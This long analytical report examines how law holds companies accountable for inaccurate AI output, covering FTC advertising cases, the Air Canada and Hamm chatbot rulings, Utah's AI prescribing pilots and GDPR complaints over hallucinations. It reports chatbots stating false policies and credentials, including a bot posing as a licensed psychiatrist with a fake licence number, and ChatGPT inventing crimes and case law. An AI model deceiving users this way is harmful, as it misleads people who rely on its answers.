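The FTC charged that DoNotPay's claims to work like a human lawyer were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Any one of these would have been enough, so the FTC did not need to work out how many of the letters were defective. A second charge covered claims the FTC considered simply false, including that DoNotPay could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address.

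DoNotPay could have gathered proper evidence without ruinous expense. It could have paid lawyers to grade 100 of its letters and 100 written by other lawyers on the same facts, without telling the graders which were which. At 15 minutes a letter, the grading would have taken 50 hours and cost $15,000 at $300 an hour, plus the cost of the lawyers' letters. If the software's letters had scored much worse, the company would have known not to run the advertisement.

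DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, dated 14 January 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years, the company may not claim that its service works like a human lawyer, or make other claims about its performance, without "competent and reliable evidence". This means evidence such as tests conducted objectively by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts. The restriction covers any online product that the company claims provides professional services, including medicine and accounting. The company must also keep any tests and complaints that cast doubt on its claims.

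DoNotPay said the FTC case concerned a few hundred customers and services it had long since discontinued, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The company had also agreed in June 2024 to settle a private lawsuit, in which a customer said some of his documents were unusable because they were "poorly or inaccurately drafted".

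### Workado's 98% accurate detector

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model behind it could reliably classify only academic writing, but Workado's users submitted marketing copy. On AI-written text that was not academic, the tool was right about 53% of the time.

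An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". It may have done much better on student essays, so a company that gives an accuracy figure needs to say what kind of text it applies to, just as Pieces Technologies needed to define its hallucination rate.

The order against Workado became final in August 2025. It bars the company from making claims about how well its AI detectors work without evidence that is sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. Timeliness matters because a detector that recognises text from last year's chatbots may miss text from newer ones. Workado must also describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The order does not require the company to pay money, but each future violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088.

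### Why neither order sets a minimum accuracy

Both orders address advertising that didn't match the product. The FTC lets each company fix this by either improving the product or promising less. Workado could lawfully sell the same detector if it advertised it as 53% accurate on marketing copy, though few people would probably buy it.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to demand more from DoNotPay. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted clear warnings that the legal advice might be inaccurate, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before and after release. The FTC refused both requests in its replies, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025). It argued that the ban on unsupported claims already addressed the conduct alleged in its complaint, that DoNotPay had overstated what the service could do.

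Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chairman four months later, gave a broader reason in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He wrote that the FTC was holding AI companies to the same standards of honesty as every other industry, and that Congress had given it no power to regulate AI as such. He saw little public interest in pursuing a company that honestly advertised a system less capable than a lawyer.

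The more accuracy a company claims for its chatbot, the more it must be able to prove. A company that advertises 98% accuracy needs evidence for that figure, but one that calls its chatbot "your brilliant new colleague" may need none. This gives cautious companies a reason to publish slogans instead of error rates, even though error rates are more useful to buyers. The FTC's 1983 statement partly addresses this by treating the sale of a product as an implied claim that it is fit for the purpose for which it is sold. A nearly useless chatbot could therefore be deceptive even without a slogan, but the FTC has not said how many wrong answers would make a chatbot unfit.

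Companies also have little guidance on what evidence would satisfy the FTC. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) describes the standards for AI performance claims as still developing and likely to require information about a model's training and testing.

### The refund that Air Canada's chatbot promised

The dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was over what the airline's chatbot told a customer about fares. Air Canada had not promoted the chatbot's abilities.

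Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and later one back, at full price. The airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

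The Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss.

The duty of care followed from the relationship between a business and its customer. The inaccuracy was easy to prove because an employee had admitted in an email that the chatbot used "misleading words".

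The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for itself. Air Canada gave no reason for this defence, which, as worded, would presumably have covered its human staff too. The tribunal saw no evidence that the airline had taken any precautions, and found it negligent.

Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was more open to dispute. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule, so Moffatt could have found the mistake with one click. But the airline did not explain why a customer should trust that page over the chatbot, and the tribunal held that Moffatt had no reason to know that the page was accurate and the chatbot was not. A different judge might have expected someone spending more than $1,600 to follow the link.

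The tribunal also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice at full price. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what it thought Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The decision contains two $10 slips in its arithmetic. With the correct sums, the damages would have been $670.88.)

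The Air Canada decision does not bind other courts and may not persuade them. In a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision in which the problem was "only rather superficially analyzed". Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada said its fare conditions protected it but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a contract term could have excluded liability.

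### Later rulings on what chatbots tell customers

A German court went further on 12 May 2026 in a case about Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company run by two doctors known to the public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. The company's website chatbot answered questions and booked appointments. When someone asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes, though neither has that qualification. Asked again, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine", a title that does not exist in Germany.

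A consumer association sued Aesthetify in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm over its chatbot's answers, under unfair competition law. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had trained it only on the company's own accurate material. The court still treated the answers as misleading commercial acts by the company itself. It held that the chatbot is not a third party and that correct programming does not exclude liability (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*).

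After the association complained, Aesthetify quickly had the chatbot reprogrammed with an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The court took this as proof that Aesthetify could control what the chatbot told people, which undermined the company's argument about the chatbot's autonomy. Aesthetify must stop making the claims or risk a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. The ruling was not yet final in June, and the court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

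DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may point to a trend of courts in effect holding companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. That description fits the Hamm decision better than *Moffatt*, where the tribunal required negligence but found it on thin evidence. The remedies also differ. The Hamm court ordered a company to stop making a false claim, and a patient seeking damages might have to prove more.

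Other German rulings protected the people and groups that AI systems had described, rather than customers. One was the Munich case about Google's overviews. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) reports another, in which a Hamburg court held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, liable for a false statement that an association had received government funding.

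As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no American decision like *Moffatt* or Hamm. California's Assembly Bill 316, enacted in 2025, already bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else's carelessness.

The FTC's deception test could in principle cover such answers too, because it does not depend on who or what wrote them. A false refund rule on an airline's website concerns cost and is likely to affect a purchase, and the FTC would not have to prove negligence. Neither the DoNotPay case nor the Workado case tested whether the law applies to such answers.

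Many disputes end without a ruling. A chatbot at BMW Toronto made a customer a buy-back offer of $27,162.79, which the dealer withdrew. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that the dealer changed its mind after the broadcaster CBC contacted it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a chatbot that issued an 80% discount code. The customer placed a large order, but the owner cancelled it and returned the deposit.

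A court might have reached different results in those two cases. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent's promise can bind a business if the business led the customer to reasonably believe that the agent was authorized to make it. A plausible price for a used car probably meets that condition, but a customer offered 80% off a large order has more reason to suspect a mistake.

### What "AI can make mistakes" changes

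Many companies now put a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under the chat window, but it gives little protection against a charge of deceptive advertising. In its 1983 statement, the FTC says it judges an advertisement by the overall impression it makes, and warns that fine print or a standard disclaimer may not correct a misleading impression. Sayyed criticises much of the agency's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy, but agrees that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service is inadequate.

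Even a prominent warning of this kind would not have helped Workado. Its customers already knew from the "98% accurate" claim that the detector made mistakes, but they needed to know that it would misjudge nearly half of the AI-written marketing copy. The warning would not have helped DoNotPay either, since human lawyers also make mistakes and subscribers would still not have known that no lawyer had tested the service. DoNotPay would also still have breached the substantiation duty, because a disclaimer is not a substitute for evidence.

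An honest disclaimer in large type beside DoNotPay's slogan, such as "We have not tested these letters, and no lawyer checks them", would have contradicted the claim to work like a lawyer. The FTC could still have found a violation if the slogan had already drawn people in, because it holds that a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

A warning is more likely to defeat a claim like Moffatt's, because the customer must have reasonably relied on the answer. The tribunal stressed that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" would have given Moffatt a reason. In *Walters*, the Georgia defamation case, similar warnings helped OpenAI, although the journalist had not believed the answer.

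On the other hand, Air Canada was held liable even though its chatbot's reply linked to the actual rule, which is more than a general warning offers. The airline also wrote the policy and could easily have checked what its chatbot said about it. A company that invites customers to ask about its fares and then tells them not to believe the answers can't easily argue that relying on those answers was unreasonable. A specific warning would work better, such as "Apply before you travel. The rules on our bereavement page override anything in this chat." If the chatbot had shown that beside its answer, Moffatt would have struggled to prove that his reliance was reasonable.

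The Hamm case is less favourable to companies that rely on warnings. Aesthetify argued that the public knows AI answers can be wrong and that patients would read the doctors' accurate profiles on the website, but the association won on every point. A filter like the one Aesthetify later added is probably safer than a disclaimer for facts that a company knows and customers rely on, such as refund rules or a doctor's qualifications. With a filter, the chatbot can decline the question and link to the page with the answer.

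## AI services approved to prescribe drugs or practise law

The FTC's case against DoNotPay was about its advertising. A state bar could have objected that the company was practising law without a licence, regardless of whether its advertising was honest or its letters were good. Every American state bans the unlicensed practice of medicine and law, and the licences go to people who have trained and passed exams.

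Bans on unlicensed practice protect accuracy indirectly. The state checks the competence of doctors and lawyers before they advise anyone, and can revoke their licences if they are careless. Language models have passed the bar exam, but no state can admit one to the bar or suspend it. A company that wants its software to do a professional's work therefore has to find a licensed person to take responsibility for it, get the rules waived, or argue that the software only provides information.

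### Where information becomes practice

State statutes typically define the practice of medicine as diagnosing, treating or prescribing for disease. Definitions of legal practice vary more, but courts often ask whether someone applied the law to a particular person's circumstances. Telling a tenant that a landlord must usually give notice before an eviction is information, while saying "Your landlord's notice was two days short, so file this form by Friday" looks much more like practice. As with investment advice, a single conversation can move from one to the other.

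American courts faced this problem well before chatbots. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, because its author had no personal relationship with his readers. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that used a questionnaire to adapt documents to each user. Within months the Texas legislature exempted software that carries a clear and conspicuous notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban. But in *In re Reynoso* (2007), another federal appeals court held that a bankruptcy website had practised law, because its software selected which legal exemptions to claim for each customer.

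A modern chatbot tailors its output more than either program does. Its provider could try to rely on the 1999 exemption in Texas, but elsewhere might only be able to argue that it sells a general tool.

Utah has dealt with the uncertainty through a December 2024 agreement with ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellness app for teenagers. The agreement gives the company 30 days to correct the problem if the app has conversations that require a therapist's licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

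### Utah's prescribing pilots

That agreement came from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a state office created in 2024. It can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a first term lasts at most 12 months, the office can extend it twice, and approval is not an endorsement.

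Doctronic was the first company to use the scheme for prescriptions. The company signed its agreement in October 2025 and started in January 2026. Its AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the software checks a prescription database for a newer dose. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in her health. If the answers fall within its guidelines, it approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal. It may not change a dose. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price as $4.

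The original list had 192 drugs and no controlled substances. It did include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. The state later removed butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because the AI starts treatment. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes an app that starts at $4.99 a month. An adult in Utah fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles, and within about 15 minutes she gets a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

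The AI can prescribe only low-risk acne treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause birth defects. Fixed rules, called hard stops, make it turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

Both companies start with doctors checking every prescription and move to lighter review in stages.

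| | Nolla Health: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 100 patients, by two doctors independently | First 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs |
| Review of every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | Next 1,000 patients |
| Review of a sample | At least 10% a month | 5–10% a month |

Accounts of Nolla's later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third, but the state's and the company's descriptions match the table. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, and no serious adverse events. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so sampling could not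 begin before 28 December 2026.

Doctronic's threshold was originally 250 patients in total, an average of little more than one for each of the 192 drugs. The software could have started renewing prescriptions for blood thinners on its own based on its record with allergy tablets. Counting each group of drugs separately largely fixes this.

### What 100 clean cases can show

If the doctors check Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and find no dangerous mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of 100 clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3% and is lower still for any higher rate. For n clean cases, the upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

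| Clean cases in a row | Upper limit on the error rate | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

One hundred cases without a serious error would therefore rule out a system that makes such errors for one patient in 20, but would provide almost no evidence about a mistake that affects one in 1,000. If the software missed a pregnancy that often, the first stage would probably show no errors, and about 20 of the first 20,000 patients would get a drug that the rules forbid them.

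Sampling would not catch such mistakes quickly either. At 2,000 prescriptions a month, about two would contain one of these errors, and a 10% sample would have a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Nolla's doctors must also review every case with a reported side effect, which helps catch errors that patients notice.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes Doctronic's proposal to the state, which cites a company study of 500 telehealth visits with no clinical hallucinations. By the same arithmetic, that result is compatible with a rate of up to one in 167 visits.

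The rule of three also depends on reviewers noticing every error. If they notice only half, the limit after 100 clean cases is 6%. The rule also depends on later patients resembling the first 100, which they may not once the app reaches people who are less comfortable with questionnaires.

Nolla's 95% agreement target is a looser test than requiring no disagreements. Software that disagreed with its reviewers in five of 100 cases would pass, although its long-run disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%. Two dermatologists might reasonably choose different creams for the same patient, but a single missed hard stop could matter more than five differences of that kind. The state sensibly counts hard stops separately and allows no misses.

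### Early results and the medical board's objection

Doctronic's first five months show how much an agreement rate depends on how a company counts it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor did not approve a renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported the AI 97% of the time. The 97% figure favours the AI because second doctors reviewed the first doctors' disagreements with it but apparently not their approvals.

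Slides that Utah prepared for its medical board make a fairer comparison, reporting that the doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. They also report that the AI generally erred towards caution and that most disagreements carried mild risk. An outside evaluation had also begun.

Agreement has another weakness, which is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention that she had started taking ibuprofen with her blood thinner, the AI and both doctors might all wrongly approve the renewal. The Oxford study of chatbot users found that people often leave out important information. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued in a letter to the board's chair that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use without a doctor.

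On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so patients were getting the normal standard of care, and reminded the members that the board's role is advisory. This answered the concern about current patients, but not about later stages, when renewals will no longer need a doctor's prior approval. The board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals.

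### Who is liable in Utah

Each prescription goes out under the name and licence of a Utah doctor. Patients keep their right to sue, and the companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Self-insurance protects a patient only as far as the company can pay. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla bars the company from excluding liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output, so Nolla cannot protect itself by telling users there to check the answers.

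The doctor's position is less clear. In its published answers, the state says the licensing standards for doctors are unchanged. But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promised not to take action against a doctor for being the named prescriber on AI renewals, as long as that is all he does and he has no direct contact with the patient or her other clinicians. This removes much of the threat to his licence. A patient could still sue him for negligence, but he may never have seen her case, and a claim against the company might be easier.

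Utah cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The software analyses images of patients' faces and recommends treatment to them, which suggests it is. She also asks whether an AI tool can prescribe at all. Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law to administer the drug, and the named doctor is presumably there to meet that requirement. Once he stops seeing prescriptions before they go out, it is debatable whether he is the one prescribing.

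### Garfield.Law in England

England's Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) waived no rules when it authorised Garfield.Law, an AI-based law firm whose approval it announced in May 2025. Philip Young, a former City litigator, and Daniel Long, a physicist, founded the firm. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims track of the county court.

English law lets anyone give most legal advice. Only a few "reserved" activities need authorisation. One is conducting litigation, which includes issuing a claim for someone else. A general-purpose chatbot can therefore tell a plumber that a customer owes him £900, but a company must be a regulated firm to start the court case for him.

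Garfield's software reads the invoice and contract, drafts reminders and a formal letter before action, prepares the claim form and guides the client towards a hearing. At launch, Garfield charged £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for the formal letter. Five hours of a solicitor's work on the plumber's claim at £200 an hour would cost more than the debt, and the winner of a small claim usually cannot recover those fees.

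The SRA asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and manage hallucinations. The software needs the client's approval for every step and may not propose case law, which the SRA regards as a high-risk area for language models. This ban prevents the software from citing invented cases, as many lawyers using AI have done in court, and it rarely limits the service because claims for unpaid invoices seldom depend on precedent. The software could still name a director as the defendant when his company owes the money, or miscalculate the interest.

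Young planned to check every output himself at first and move to sampling later, much as Utah's companies do. The SRA has not published an error rate that Garfield must meet or a number of cases it must complete before sampling begins, so the person whose licence is at stake decides when to make the change. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, the firm must carry indemnity insurance, and small businesses can generally complain to the Legal Ombudsman. A solicitor whose firm sent out bad claims could lose the right to practise, whereas Utah has promised its named prescribers some protection from discipline.

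### States that forbid the role or the title

Illinois bars AI from acting as a therapist. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, though using it for notes requires the client's consent if sessions are recorded. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or detect clients' emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

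Under this law, a therapy chatbot is unlawful however accurate or well tested it is. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so a company can still sell a wellness app, as it can under the FDA's policy.

California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using terms, in advertising or in the system's output, that imply that the AI holds a health care licence or that a licensed person is providing the advice. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and the professional licensing boards can pursue it. An app called "Your AI Dermatologist" would probably break this law, but it could give the same advice under the name "SkinHelper" without breaking it. California's ordinary ban on unlicensed practice would still apply.

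The California rule is easier to enforce, because a regulator needs only a screenshot. It also corrects the belief that a chatbot has a licence, which makes users more likely to trust a wrong answer. But someone who knows a chatbot has no licence may still follow its advice.

### Lawsuits over unlicensed practice

In the best-known suit of this kind, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in an Illinois federal court in March 2026. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against Nippon in 2024. According to the complaint, she later showed ChatGPT her lawyer's explanation of why she could not reopen the case, and the chatbot encouraged her doubts about him. She then allegedly dismissed him and filed dozens of papers with ChatGPT's help, including one that cited an invented case. Nippon is seeking about $10.3 million, mostly in punitive damages, for unlicensed practice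 of law, abuse of process and interference with the settlement. OpenAI said the complaint had no merit.

Nippon can point out that ChatGPT applied the law to one person's dispute and drafted her court papers, and that courts have treated this as practising law when a human did it for a stranger. OpenAI's usage policy also forbids tailored legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement, so the company can hardly argue that the activity never needed one. However, Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and decided what to file. Bans on unlicensed practice mainly protect people who receive bad advice, whereas Nippon was harmed by having to pay lawyers to answer her filings.

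Earlier suits did not resolve the question. The customer whose case DoNotPay settled in 2024 had also accused it of practising law without a licence. MillerKing, an Illinois law firm, sued DoNotPay on similar grounds, but a federal judge dismissed the case in November 2023 because the firm had not shown that it lost any business.

A state may have an easier case because it doesn't have to prove a loss. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which hosts chatbots with invented personalities. The state alleges that one of them told an investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number. A court could rule on that claim without deciding how much medical information a chatbot may give, since no reading of the law lets an unlicensed speaker pose as a doctor.

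### Access to services and its critics

Supporters of these services compare them with the care people get now. Doctronic's proposal notes that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in JAMA Health Forum, agrees that access is a problem. Many patients cannot easily afford or get an appointment, pharmacists generally cannot renew prescriptions, and doctors who renew them by email are often not paid for it. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting may be harmed more than one whose prescription is renewed without close review. Doctors also often renew prescriptions without talking to the patient, and in those cases Doctronic's questions are an improvement.

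The gap in legal help is even larger. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no help or not enough for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Upsolve, a charity that wants trained non-lawyers to advise people sued over debts, has argued that New York's ban on such advice violates free speech. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the strictest constitutional test did not apply to the ban and sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider under a more lenient one.

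Critics reply that a cheap service can leave out part of the job. ACP points out that doctors sometimes discover that a condition has worsened when they handle a refill request. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reports that associations of doctors and pharmacists objected to the Utah pilot on the broader ground that AI "should NOT be making care decisions". Bad legal help may cost other people money, as Nippon says happened to it.

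The access argument is strongest when people would otherwise get no help, the task is narrow and someone can undo a mistake. Prescribing acne cream or drafting a payment reminder meets those conditions, because someone can correct an overlong course or bad wording. Renewing a blood thinner meets them less well. Utah's monthly reports cover agreement rates, referrals to doctors, complaints and known harms. To test the argument directly, the state would also need to know whether patients who use the service miss fewer doses or are hospitalised less often than similar patients who wait for a doctor.

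## European Union rules on accurate personal data and high-risk AI

American and British accuracy duties mostly depend on the speaker's industry or profession. European Union law also has an accuracy duty that applies in every industry, though only to information about people. It is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets an accuracy requirement only for systems it classes as high-risk. A new directive on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation when faulty software injures them.

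### The accuracy principle in the GDPR

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable living person, so the rule covers a false entry in a medical record but not a false claim about a company or a medicine.

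Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed. A patient could use it if an AI-written hospital summary left out her penicillin allergy, even if the omission had not yet harmed her. A regulator can fine an organisation that breaches the accuracy principle up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People who suffer loss or distress can also sue.

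Accuracy depends on what the data are for. Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice agreed that his answers were personal data, but said he could not have the wrong ones corrected, because the script was meant to show what he knew on the day. A chatbot provider could similarly argue that its model exists to produce plausible text, so an invented sentence is not inaccurate for that purpose, although someone who asks a chatbot about a neighbour usually wants facts.

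### The murders that ChatGPT invented

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer also correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

In March 2025, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of killing his children. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb says it wants the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and adjust the model, and suggests a fine. OpenAI told the BBC that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved with online search (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed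 his children*).

Unlike Mark Walters in his Georgia defamation case, Holmen does not have to show that a reader could reasonably have believed the story. How the story reads may still matter under the GDPR, because Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether a hallucination counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. On that test, a tale in which Holmen slays a dragon would probably fall outside the GDPR, but a murder story with his real name, town and family looks like a statement of fact.

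### Why a provider cannot simply correct the model

Training spreads what a language model learns across billions of numbers, so an error cannot be corrected by editing one field, the way a bank corrects a customer's date of birth. The false story about Holmen probably did not appear in any training document, so there may be no source to delete either.

In April 2024 noyb filed an earlier complaint in Austria because ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the data on certain prompts but could not correct it.

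A provider may not be able to find everything its training data contain about a person. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a data access complaint that the regulator closed in May 2025. OpenAI explained that its training data are not indexed by person. It could search for an identifier such as an email address, and did not find the complainant's, but it could not find every passing mention of a person. It said it would filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs.

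Several partial remedies remain, each with a drawback:

- **Search.** With a search tool, the model can look Holmen up instead of guessing. noyb accepts that ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer after OpenAI added one, but fears that the false data may remain in the model.
- **Filters.** OpenAI could block answers that contain his name. This would also block true statements, and answers about anyone else with the same name.
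- **Further training.** OpenAI could train the model not to repeat the story, but a differently worded question might still bring it out.
- **Retraining.** Building the model again without his data would be very expensive. It might not help if the story came from no document in the first place.

European regulators have not agreed on whether a language model itself contains personal data that could need correcting. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data, so people's data rights apply only to a system's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, concluded in December 2024 that the answer depends on the model. If Hamburg is right, reliably filtering false personal data from outputs might satisfy the law. The privacy group noyb maintains that the GDPR applies equally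 to false data inside a system and false data shown to users.

### Where the complaints and the Italian fine stand

The EDPB set up a task force on ChatGPT in 2023, after Italy's regulator temporarily blocked the service. Its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) accepts that OpenAI processes data to train the model, not necessarily to provide accurate information. But it notes that users are likely to take the answers as accurate, and concludes that the accuracy principle applies in any case. It also rejects technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR.

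The task force wanted OpenAI to warn users that answers may be made up, but found such warnings "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The task force did not specify what would be sufficient, and the law firm William Fry notes that these were only "preliminary views".

Ireland's Data Protection Commission now has both of noyb's complaints. OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024, and under the GDPR the regulator where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed the first complaint as pending in late 2025. The Holmen complaint was pending on 24 November 2026, 20 months after noyb filed it, and the case log has no entry after June 2025. Accuracy does not seem to be a priority for the Irish regulator.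 The chapter on AI technologies in its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) has headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for accuracy.

Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and ordered a public awareness campaign. The breaches it announced concerned an unreported data leak, the legal basis for training, transparency and age checks, so upholding the fine would have settled little about false answers. The Court of Rome annulled the whole order on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches. In its full reasoning, published in May, the court found that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI at all, according to PPC Land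 (2026).

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) adds that no other European authority has published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. The GDPR's accuracy duty has applied to ChatGPT for four years, but it is still unclear what OpenAI must do to comply.

### Which AI systems are high-risk

The AI Act avoids the problem of judging single statements by regulating how well a system performs overall. A system is high-risk if its intended use is on a list in the Act's Annex III. The list, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes three uses that resemble earlier cases:

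- **Credit.** It covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those for detecting fraud. Systems that assess companies are outside.
- **Insurance.** It covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health insurance, but not car or home insurance.
- **Courts.** It covers systems that help a judge to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case. A lawyer's research tool is outside, even if it invents the cases in her brief.

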